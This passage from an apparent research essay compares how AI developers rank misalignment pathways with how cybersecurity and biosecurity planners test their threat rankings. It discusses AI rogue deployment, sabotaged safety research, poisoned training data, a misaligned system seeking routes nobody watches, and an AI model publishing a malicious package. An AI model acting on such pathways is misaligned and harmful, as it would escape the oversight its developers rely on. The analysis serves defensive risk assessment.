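METR had much more access when it reviewed a different part of the August report, on AI systems that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This also matters for the misalignment pathways, because the more research a company hands to its models, the more damage they could do by performing it badly.

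Other readers have to rely on what Anthropic chooses to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the August disclosures alarming but the report moderately reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst of it without saying so.

### How other developers choose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have started from capabilities more than from detailed pathways. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives priority to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It judged that AI self-improvement met these criteria, and put deliberate underperformance, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards on a second list for further research. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes a framework easier to apply, but it can lower a pathway's priority simply because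 nobody has found a good test for it.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focus on what they call instrumental reasoning. They assess whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control if nobody adds further safeguards. Many pathways would require that ability, including some that nobody has listed, so the framework depends less on a complete list. But it is less useful for deciding which pathway to defend against first, and it could miss harm from a reckless model that doesn't try to be stealthy.

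METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a single pathway, rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without their developer's permission. Using one pathway makes the companies easier to compare than four separate lists would. But according to a passage quoted in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR excluded "all forms of indirect undermining of human control" to concentrate on direct and rapid takeover. Corrupted safety research and poisoned training data are indirect, as are most of the pathways on Anthropic's list, so a company could do well in METR's assessment and still be exposed to them.

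## How cybersecurity checks its assumptions about attackers

A company that defends a computer network also has to guess which route an attacker will take. It has far more evidence than an AI developer does, because criminals attack networks every day and security firms record many of the attempts. Researchers can use these records to test whether a list of routes is reasonably complete and whether attackers behave as a ranking of those routes predicts.

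### Listing the routes

STRIDE, a method that Microsoft developed, starts from a diagram of the system. The diagram shows users, programs, data stores and the information that flows between them. An analyst goes through it piece by piece, looking for six kinds of threat:

- **spoofing:** posing as another user or program
- **tampering:** changing data or software without permission
- **repudiation:** being able to deny having done something
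- **information disclosure:** getting hold of private data
- **denial of service:** making something unavailable to the people who need it
- **elevation of privilege:** gaining access that the system normally protects.

Not every threat applies to every part of a system. In an online newspaper, all six apply to the program that serves the articles, but only two apply to subscribers: someone could pose as a subscriber, or a subscriber could deny having placed an order.

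An attack tree instead starts at the top with the attacker's goal, such as getting a subscriber's card number, and branches into ways to achieve it. It uses the same "and" and "or" gates as a fault tree. The reference book on STRIDE includes 12 similar trees, which analysts use as checklists.

MITRE ATT&CK is a public database of techniques that attackers have already used. It sorts them under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data. Unlike STRIDE and attack trees, ATT&CK mostly can't reveal a route that nobody has tried, but an analyst who uses it knows that each technique has worked for someone.

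None of these methods gives a probability for each route, and all depend on assumptions about the system and the attacker. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) observe in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts tend to leave those assumptions unstated.

### How much a careful list leaves out

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many threats STRIDE users find and miss. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams to analyse a newspaper publishing system. Security experts listed the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system, then checked each team's report against that list. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have done better.

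In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 21 real threats each and missed 39. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with some security controls and did slightly worse, at 76% and 31%. A threat's absence from a team's list was therefore very little evidence that it did not apply.

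The teams varied widely in how many threats they found. One found 53 and missed two, though it also reported 15 false ones, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. Teams that thought the search was harder tended to do better, so a team's confidence in its list may be a poor sign that it is complete.

Professionals might well do better than students. But the test was lenient in one respect, because overlooking a threat lowered a score only if the catalogue already contained it. AI developers have no agreed catalogue to score themselves against, so nobody can calculate what share of the possible pathways Anthropic's eight represent.

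When people assess risk also affects which threats they list. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared people who assessed risk from the start with people who left it until the end. The first group found twice as many high-priority threats and described them in more detail. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner.

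### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

Rankings of software flaws are the easiest to test because there are so many flaws. More than 25,000 new ones became public in 2022, and companies typically fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month. Many companies choose which to fix by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. However, attackers may have no interest in a severe flaw.

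The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a particular software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, a machine-learning model that uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, who makes the software and whether anyone has published code to exploit it.

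The developers trained the model on data up to October 2022 and had it make forecasts on 1 December. They then compared those forecasts with the attempts that security firms' sensors recorded over the next 30 days. They used two measures:

**coverage = exploited flaws that were fixed ÷ all exploited flaws**

**efficiency = exploited flaws that were fixed ÷ all flaws that were fixed**

Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, attackers will go after 50 of them, and the staff have time to fix 100. If the 100 they fix include 30 of the 50, coverage is 60% and efficiency is 30%. If they fixed only the ten flaws they thought most likely to be attacked and were right about nine, efficiency would rise to 90% but coverage would fall to 18%. If they could fix everything, coverage would be 100% and efficiency 5%. To be fair, two rankings should therefore only be compared at the same amount of work, as in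 the first two rows of this table.

| Which flaws to fix | Share of all published flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest severity (CVSS of 9.1 or more) | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Those on the US government's list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Those with a ready-made attack in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

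For the same amount of work, defenders who used EPSS would have covered almost three times as many exploited flaws as those who went by severity. Fixing 15% of flaws at random would have covered about 15% of the exploited ones, so severity was only about twice as good as chance. To cover 82% of exploited flaws, defenders would have had to fix 58.1% of all published flaws if they went by severity, and 7.3% if they used EPSS.

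The Metasploit rule was crude but did surprisingly well. Although it required nearly twice as many fixes as the government's list, it beat the list on both measures by selecting flaws for which someone had already done much of the attacker's work.

Jacobs and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were realistic, for instance whether attackers tried to exploit about 30% of the flaws with a 30% forecast. The probabilities were mostly realistic. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.016, where 0 is perfect. That is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because attackers tried to exploit only about 4% of flaws that month, and giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04.

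EPSS estimates only the chance that attackers will attempt a route, which is one factor in the route's risk. Its developers count any recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not estimate the damage from an attack or allow for a particular company's defences. CVSS measures severity, which the comparison shows is a poor substitute for likelihood, but a company still needs to know which attacks would hurt it most.

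Both systems did worse in a more recent test. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared the 5% of flaws that each system ranked highest in the same pool. For 2025, the top 1,919 flaws under EPSS included 16 of the 40 that attackers exploited, while the top 1,919 under CVSS included five. In a smaller first-quarter group, the CVSS selection included four of 11 and the EPSS selection three, but a different way of breaking ties could have reversed that order. Ties matter a great deal for CVSS because 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws in its 2025 selection had the same score of 9.8.

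EPSS caught 40% of exploited flaws in 2025, compared with 90% in its developers' test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer test allowed a third as much work and counted far fewer flaws as exploited. Even so, a planner who remembered only the 90% figure would have been badly misled.

FIRST doesn't release the data or code behind EPSS, so the model itself is hard to inspect. But anyone can download a day's scores, wait a month and check them against what happened. The developers have used the same kind of feedback to improve the system. The first version forecast a year ahead, which users found impractical because they plan repairs month by month. On the December 2022 data, with each version at its best balance between coverage and efficiency, coverage rose from 31% in the first version to 68% in the third, and efficiency rose from 43% to 79%.

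### Do attackers avoid work?

EPSS can predict what attackers will do, but it doesn't explain why. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested an explanation close to least-effort reasoning. They proposed that attackers won't build a new exploit (a working way to use a flaw) while an old one is still profitable.

In their model, an attacker pays a large cost once to build an exploit and very little to keep using it. Income falls as people update their machines. If a share *θ* of *N* machines has the flaw, and people fix them at rate *λ*, the number still vulnerable after time *t* is:

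**Nθe^(−λt)**

Suppose that 400,000 machines have a flaw and that people fix 90% of them within six months. About 126,000 are still vulnerable after three months and 4,000 after a year. At some point the attacker needs new victims, and has to decide whether another exploit is worth building. Waiting is better if:

**C ÷ (rN) > δ ÷ (λ + δ) × the extra share of machines that the new exploit would reach**

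Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the income from each machine, and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. If both flaws are in the same version of the same program, the new exploit reaches no extra machines, so the right-hand side is zero and the attacker should wait if the new exploit costs anything. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will rarely use two flaws in one version of a program.

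Allodi and colleagues tested this on about two million attack signatures, the traces by which Symantec's security software recognised an attack. The records came from more than a million machines and covered up to three years. The researchers compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the second used the same flaw as the first.

For every type of software, a second attack usually exploited the same flaw as the first. Reusing the old flaw remained more likely than using a new one until about 800 days had passed. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about a fifth still used the same flaw.

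The results for servers were less clear. Internet Explorer, an apparent exception because attackers had used two flaws in version 7, fits the model quite well. The code for one exploit was essentially the other's, rearranged and with renamed variables, so the second exploit had taken almost no work to make.

The two million signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines came under attack. The same pattern could arise if very few people had the skill to write exploits, or if attackers had trouble finding suppliers. Allodi and colleagues can't rule out either explanation, though they think competition between sellers on underground markets counts against the first. Another limitation is that they collected the data in 2013.

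Newer figures support the same conclusion. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, looked at how often attackers used flaws on the US government's list. Nearly half of the flaws with detectable activity were attacked almost every day, and 80% of those frequently attacked flaws dated from before 2024. The longer a flaw had gone without an attack, the less likely it was to be attacked in the next 30 days.

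This supports one part of least-effort reasoning well, since many criminals do keep using an easy method for years. But they also consider what a method gains them. The attacker in the model weighs cost against income, much as in the value formula, and in the data attackers favoured flaws that gave them more control over a machine. The finding that costs affect when attackers adopt new tools is also mildly encouraging for Google DeepMind's attempt to track the cost of each stage of an attack.

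The study is less helpful for predicting what happens after a developer blocks a route completely. These attackers were able to keep using old exploits because defenders closed the old routes slowly and unevenly. Under the model, they would have switched to new exploits sooner if everyone had updated on the same day.

### What works in a test and what happens in a breach

Many companies hire red teams to attack them. A red team can find which routes would work, but real attackers also care about how long a route takes and what they would gain from it. Breach records show which routes attackers used, at least in attacks that succeeded and somebody noticed.

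Verizon has data on deception from both simulated campaigns and real breaches. In the simulations, the typical success rate was 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email, so a planner who ranked routes by success would put voice and text first. In real breaches, phishing was the way in 16% of the time and pretexting 6%. Phishing mostly involves sending out messages and waiting, while pretexting requires the attacker to keep up a false story in conversation with the victim, often by phone. The categories overlap, so the comparison is rough, but a phone call takes more of an attacker's time than a mass email, and success rates don't account for that.

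Breach records can also support more than one ranking. In the latest edition of Verizon's report, which covers more than 22,000 breaches, exploiting a software flaw was the most common way in for the first time. Its share rose from 20% to 31%, while the share of breaches that began with the abuse of passwords and other credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall came from Verizon's decision to count pretexting separately; otherwise the figure would have been 16%. Counting credential abuse at any stage of a breach, not just the start, puts it first, at 39%.

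A company needs the first ranking if it wants to know where intruders will probably enter, and the second if it wants to guard a step that many routes share, as planners might do to defend against a misaligned system.

The order can also change while attackers' goals stay the same. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise in exploited flaws mainly to slow repairs, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38% a year earlier, and the typical time to fix them rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had about 50% more flaws to fix. Verizon has also begun to collect more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, so some of the change may reflect which breaches it heard about.

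### Attacks that the data miss

If EPSS fails to predict an attack that the sensors also miss, its measured accuracy doesn't fall. The sensors mostly detect attacks they have been programmed to recognise. They also tend to sit where a network meets the public internet, so they are worse at detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment.

A ranking's published coverage can be much higher than its true coverage because it counts only the exploited flaws that sensors detect. Suppose that attackers exploit 100 flaws and the sensors detect attacks on 60 of them. If a ranking catches 54 of those 60 but only four of the other 40, its published coverage will be 90% and its true coverage 58%, and nobody could detect the gap from the published figure alone.

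The records also consist overwhelmingly of mass crime. Allodi and colleagues separate mass attackers, who want as many machines as possible, from specialised groups that choose a few valuable targets. A specialised group can study its victim and prepare an attack nobody has seen before. Such groups carry out only a small fraction of attacks, so a ranking could miss all of those attacks and still perform well overall. EPSS also can't score a flaw until someone makes it public. High coverage is therefore little reassurance to a ministry worried about foreign spies. Some criminals don't fit the work-averse pattern either. Those who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards, for example, have only a few methods but update them quickly.

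EPSS scores are public, so attackers could also look for flaws with low scores, expecting that few companies had fixed them. Most criminals have little reason to do this while so many well-known flaws stay open. In Verizon's data, 35% of the flaws on the government's list were still open four weeks after detection. An attacker with one particular target would have more reason to look for low-scoring flaws.

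### How quickly a tested ranking can age

The work-averse model depends on new exploits being expensive. If their cost fell to zero, the attacker in the model could use any flaw at any time, which is the "all-powerful" attacker that Allodi and colleagues argued against. AI could lower the cost toward zero.

Verizon found that, up to late 2025, criminals mostly used AI to build malicious software of familiar kinds. The typical technique already appeared in 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5% of cases involved a rare one. But Verizon warned that this assessment might already be out of date when it was published in May 2026, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

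A recent study suggests what the change might look like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. They rated 33% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% from the second six months.

Analysts have usually judged attackers by their technical skill and by how many techniques they use. Neither was much use here. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the full score. The group with the highest possible score used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had AI agents carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. ATT&CK, a list built from past attacks, had an entry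 for each technique but none for an AI system that strings them together, which was the new part of this attack.

These scores measure how much an account worried Anthropic. EPSS's developers check their scores against attempted attacks, but nobody has checked these scores against the damage that followed. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

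Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products recognised it. Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how common such attacks have become.

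These attacks also don't refute the work-averse model, which already assumed that disguising old software took little effort and creating new exploits took much more. Anthropic's strongest models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but the company found no use of them in these attacks. The best check would be to repeat the 2013 measurement. If attackers now abandoned an old flaw after 80 days instead of 800, defenders would know that a central assumption behind their priorities no longer held.

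### What carries over to misaligned AI systems

AI developers could copy much of the procedure. Before using a new model internally, a developer could rank the kinds of misbehaviour it expects and decide how much of the model's activity its reviewers will check. Some months later, it could report the ranking's coverage and efficiency, and whether the ranking worked better than a crude rule such as "check wherever the model has the most access".

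The reviewers would also have to check a random sample of everything else. EPSS's sensors record attacks on a flaw whether or not anyone ranked it highly. A developer that checked only what it had ranked highly would never discover what the ranking had missed, so its coverage would seem perfect.

AI threat modelers would find comparable data much harder to get. EPSS's developers had 6.4 million records of attempts to exploit more than 12,000 software flaws, made by many attackers acting separately. Far fewer incidents with AI models have been recorded, and they are less independent than crimes by different gangs because copies of a model share the same training. AI developers also replace each model within months, and the next one may behave quite differently.

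Security planners also know roughly what most criminals want, which is money, and what it takes to get it. For a misaligned system, they would have to guess at both. A person may keep using an old exploit because writing a new one takes weeks of work, but effort seemed to be little obstacle for Mythos 5 when it published its malicious package. Evidence that people avoid work is therefore a poor reason to expect such a system to avoid it.

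The stakes also affect what counts as a good score. A company that can recover from most break-ins would welcome a ranking with 90% coverage. That figure is much less reassuring if a single missed route could lead to a permanent catastrophe, particularly if the AI system looked for a route that nobody was watching. The closest human comparison is a skilled group that prepares a new attack for one target, and cybersecurity's data are weakest on such attacks.

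## How biosecurity checks its assumptions with few attacks to learn from

People who plan against bioterrorism have only a handful of attacks to study, spread over decades, and most of those failed. This puts them much closer to AI threat modelers, who also have no catastrophes to count, than to cybersecurity teams, who can wait a month and count which flaws criminals exploited.

### Two attacks that upset expectations

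Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had plenty of money, members with science degrees and a leader who preached that the world would soon end. It clearly wanted mass deaths, although many terrorism researchers had assumed that terrorists cared more about publicity. Yet MIT Technology Review recounts that the cult's anthrax attacks in 1993 killed nobody. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, used a nerve agent rather than a biological weapon.

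Aum evidently needed more than intent, money and qualifications. Its leader valued loyalty over competence, and the cult's secrecy made it hard to get help from anyone who knew more. A planner who counted only laboratories and degrees would have missed these organisational weaknesses. Neighbours complained of a foul smell during one of the 1993 attempts, but investigators took years to work out the cause, so even this short record of attacks may be incomplete.

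In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters arrived just after the attacks of 11 September, and many people suspected foreign terrorists or a hostile state. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later said the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains.

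If the FBI is right, the attacker had the skill and access that Aum lacked, and got them from a programme meant to protect the public. He may not have wanted mass deaths, since the letters mentioned anthrax or told readers to take an antibiotic.

Ranking attackers by money and murderous intent would have put Aum near the top and a government scientist near the bottom. Two cases can't establish the opposite order, but they do show that such a ranking leaves out how well a group works together and what access an attacker starts with. A misaligned AI system working inside its developer would resemble the scientist more than the cult, because it would start with access that people had given it for good reasons.

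The harm from an attack is also hard to estimate from so few cases. An article in MIT Technology Review compared seven estimates of deaths from an anthrax attack. The lowest estimate alone ranged from zero to more than a thousand deaths for the same amount of material.

### Fixed probabilities for an attacker's choices

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens to guide spending on defences. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how it worked. Analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step from the decision to attack to the casualties. Dozens of experts gave probabilities for the branches, including those where terrorists choose a target or a pathogen. Computer models then estimated the harm at the end of each path.

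Engineers use event trees for reactor accidents and storms, which don't react to precautions. Terrorists adapt to precautions, but if the government stockpiles a vaccine against one pathogen, the tree's probability for that pathogen stays the same until someone asks the experts again.

DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the assessment, and this became the review committee's main objection. In the chapter National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, part of the committee's 2008 report, the reviewers argue that the probability of each attack should come out of the analysis instead of going into it. One of their three alternatives has three stages:

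1. The government chooses its defences, which the attacker can see.
2. The attacker chooses whichever attack would then do the most damage.
3. The government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought.

The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the faults in it. One was a disease model too detailed for any existing data to support, which made the results look more precise than they were.

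Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the committee, add that multiplying many small probabilities makes each threat look negligible. They say the method would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September because experts would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon. This is less convincing than the main objection, because if there are a thousand equally likely plots, each should get a probability of 0.1%, and a planner can add them up. The tree is wrong when it models the choice among those plots as unrelated to what the attacker wants.

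DHS (2008) replied that its experts had thought about terrorists' aims before giving their estimates. It also objected that the committee's models assume attackers know which choice will do the most harm, even though the government's own models can't always predict that. A realistic model would need data on how much harm the terrorists *expect* to do, and DHS thought nobody had that data.

The committee called its three-stage model very conservative, because a government using it would prepare for the worst possible attack, and considered this good management. But that government could spend heavily on defending against an attack that no real group could carry out, and Aum's failures suggest that this is a serious possibility. DHS's experts could in principle allow for incompetent attackers, but nobody could tell from their final numbers whether they had.

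Both sides were also defending their own methods. DHS noted that Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, had spent the previous year promoting one of the committee's proposed alternatives at conferences. DHS's reply relied on a technical note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who later defended DHS's approach in a journal.

### What an attacker might learn first

In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend using expert probabilities to estimate terrorism risk. They accept that terrorists adapt and suggest that game theory could help, but they still multiply the probabilities by the consequences, much as the formula for the risk from an AI pathway does. They treat a probability about terrorists as the same kind of thing as a probability about an earthquake, since both depend on what the person giving them currently knows.

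Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an attacker may know things the defender doesn't, and may also know the defender's own ranking of attacks. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker then chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking come true even if the defender had drawn it up at random. AI developers that publish lists of pathways could face either problem if their models read the lists.

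Secrecy wouldn't solve everything, because attackers can also do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can afford to cut the deaths from B to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker can't test B in advance | Attacker can find out whether B will work |
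|---|---|---|
| Strong defence against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Weaker defence against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can't learn more always chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But an attacker who can test B will discover 40% of the time that it would fail, and will switch to A, which is undefended. The defender then does better with the weaker defence against both. The defender's original probabilities were correct in both cases, but they didn't include what the attacker would learn.

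When defenders don't know what attackers can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In this example, that is the weaker defence against both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths instead of 180,000. Their examples prove that a ranking based on expert probabilities can mislead, but they use invented attackers, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

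Ezell responded that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they lack, and that nobody has shown that the formula works better than chance.

Parnell, Smith and Moxley published a fuller version of the three-stage alternative in 2010 and demonstrated it on invented data. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), they found that treating an attacker's decisions as random could change the ranking and understate the risk. They would still use ordinary probabilities for what attackers are capable of, how vulnerable targets are and how much harm would follow. So the disagreement is only about the attacker's choice, which is also the factor for which AI threat modelers have the least evidence.

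### Asking experts about the next attack

In early 2010 a US commission under former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent said that a bioterrorist attack was highly likely within four years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) reports that the commission expected the attack to "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies", and disagrees. No such attack happened. One miss can't refute the forecast, since even good 80% forecasts fail one time in five. But the commission was also pressing for more spending on vaccines, and a warning with a deadline helps make that case whether or not it is well calibrated.

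In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) studied how much experts differ by putting the same questions to 59 US experts in biology and security in two anonymous rounds. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie 2015), a presentation of the results, reports "large disagreement" about the threat. Its chart shows answers from 5% to 75% on whether intelligence agencies would give usable warning of an attack.

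The panel did agree that an attack by a state was significantly less likely than one by terrorists or other non-state groups. Among non-state attackers, it ranked religious extremists first, but not significantly ahead of others such as disgruntled individuals. A planner could therefore use the survey to choose between these broad categories but not to rank the attackers within them. Some of the agreement was also vague. When Boddie and her colleagues asked whether there was a "red line" that research on biological threats should not cross, 51 of the 59 said yes, but few could say where it was.

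In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

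Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests soon indicated that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done so. Anyone who took their conditional forecast seriously should then have immediately raised their estimate most of the way from 0.3% to 1.5%. The error in the experts' expectations about AI became visible within months because the study asked about AI models and epidemics separately. If the institute had asked only about epidemics, nobody would have noticed that those expectations were years out of date.

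### Trials of a single step

Researchers can also run experiments on one step of a pathway. These trials usually measure uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task. In an early exercise that RAND published in 2024, small teams played attackers and wrote plans. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because it tested planning on paper with models that are long out of date.

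*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of standard tasks. Three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus, and the researchers used a harmless one. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

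Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model to estimate AI's effect on a typical task.

A separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on computer-based biology problems that involved no lab work. The table compares the two studies.

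| What the researchers measured | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Success at a typical laboratory task, from the combined model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer-based problems | over 17% | about 5% | 4.16 (ratio of odds) | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The laboratory trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The trial's results are compatible with AI making novices much less likely to finish the core tasks, or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than those they observed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

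The AI seemed to help somewhat with parts of the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI clearly helped a lot on the computer-based problems, except on one set of long written answers about viruses, where the two groups did about equally well.

Neither result sets an upper limit on what current models can do. The laboratory participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

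### Does hands-on skill still stand in the way?

Biosecurity researchers have argued for decades about tacit knowledge, the kind that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. For example, a biologist may not be able to describe what healthy cells look like. Historians of state weapons programmes have argued that even well-funded efforts were held back because they had too little of this knowledge and passed it on poorly. If they are right, a novice may still be far from success even with an AI model that can supply everything in the textbooks. Others expect better instructions, simpler equipment and automation to make practice matter less.

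Some details of the laboratory trial do not fit the historians' view neatly, even though the gap between the laboratory and computer-based results appears to support it. Growing cells depends heavily on hands-on skill, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult, but more than half of the group without AI succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people can learn some tacit knowledge by watching someone else.

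In the DNA assembly task, much of the trouble was that the models often gave wrong answers and novices didn't know enough to notice. AI users asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's manual skills. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is one large barrier that protects every step equally.

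It also didn't test the kind of difficulty that seems to have defeated Aum. Participants had a working, stocked laboratory, did each task separately and had nothing to hide. They didn't have to find suppliers, keep a group together or recover from a failure that nobody dared report to the leader.

### From one step to a whole pathway

Whether a trial result on one step changes a pathway's place in a ranking depends on estimates for the other steps, which the trial didn't measure. Suppose that the laboratory work in a biological pathway has a 5% chance of success and that the remaining steps together have a 2% chance. The whole pathway then has a 0.1% chance. If a rival pathway has a 0.3% chance, doubling the laboratory work's chance of success raises the biological pathway to 0.2% and leaves it in second place. Multiplying it by five raises the pathway to 0.5% and puts it first.

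*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses tests of AI models to estimate, stage by stage, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It estimates that this chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers reached similar medians, though all of the forecasts were very uncertain. Much of the total depends on the assumed size of an epidemic, which uplift trials don't measure.

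A survey about Active Site's trial shows how much weight forecasters give to a single step. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. When respondents were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose only to 0.7%.

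This is roughly the answer to expect from someone who thought a third of the risk depended on novices' skill. That view could be sensible, because the question also covered accidental laboratory leaks and because a skilled attacker needs less help. The 2001 letters are a reminder that the most dangerous person may not be a novice.

RAND's study of extinction found that a misaligned AI system would need people to help it. Uplift trials give some evidence about whether inexperienced helpers could do the laboratory work, but not about whether the system would choose that pathway over a cyberattack or could persuade anyone to help.

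### What can be checked without an attack

Active Site's trial also gave experts something rare in this field, a forecast they could check within months. Parry and colleagues had collected predictions before the results came out. These are the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 general forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
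| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 people, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the result is weak grounds for ignoring virologists. Recording forecasts before each trial would show whether the pattern repeats.

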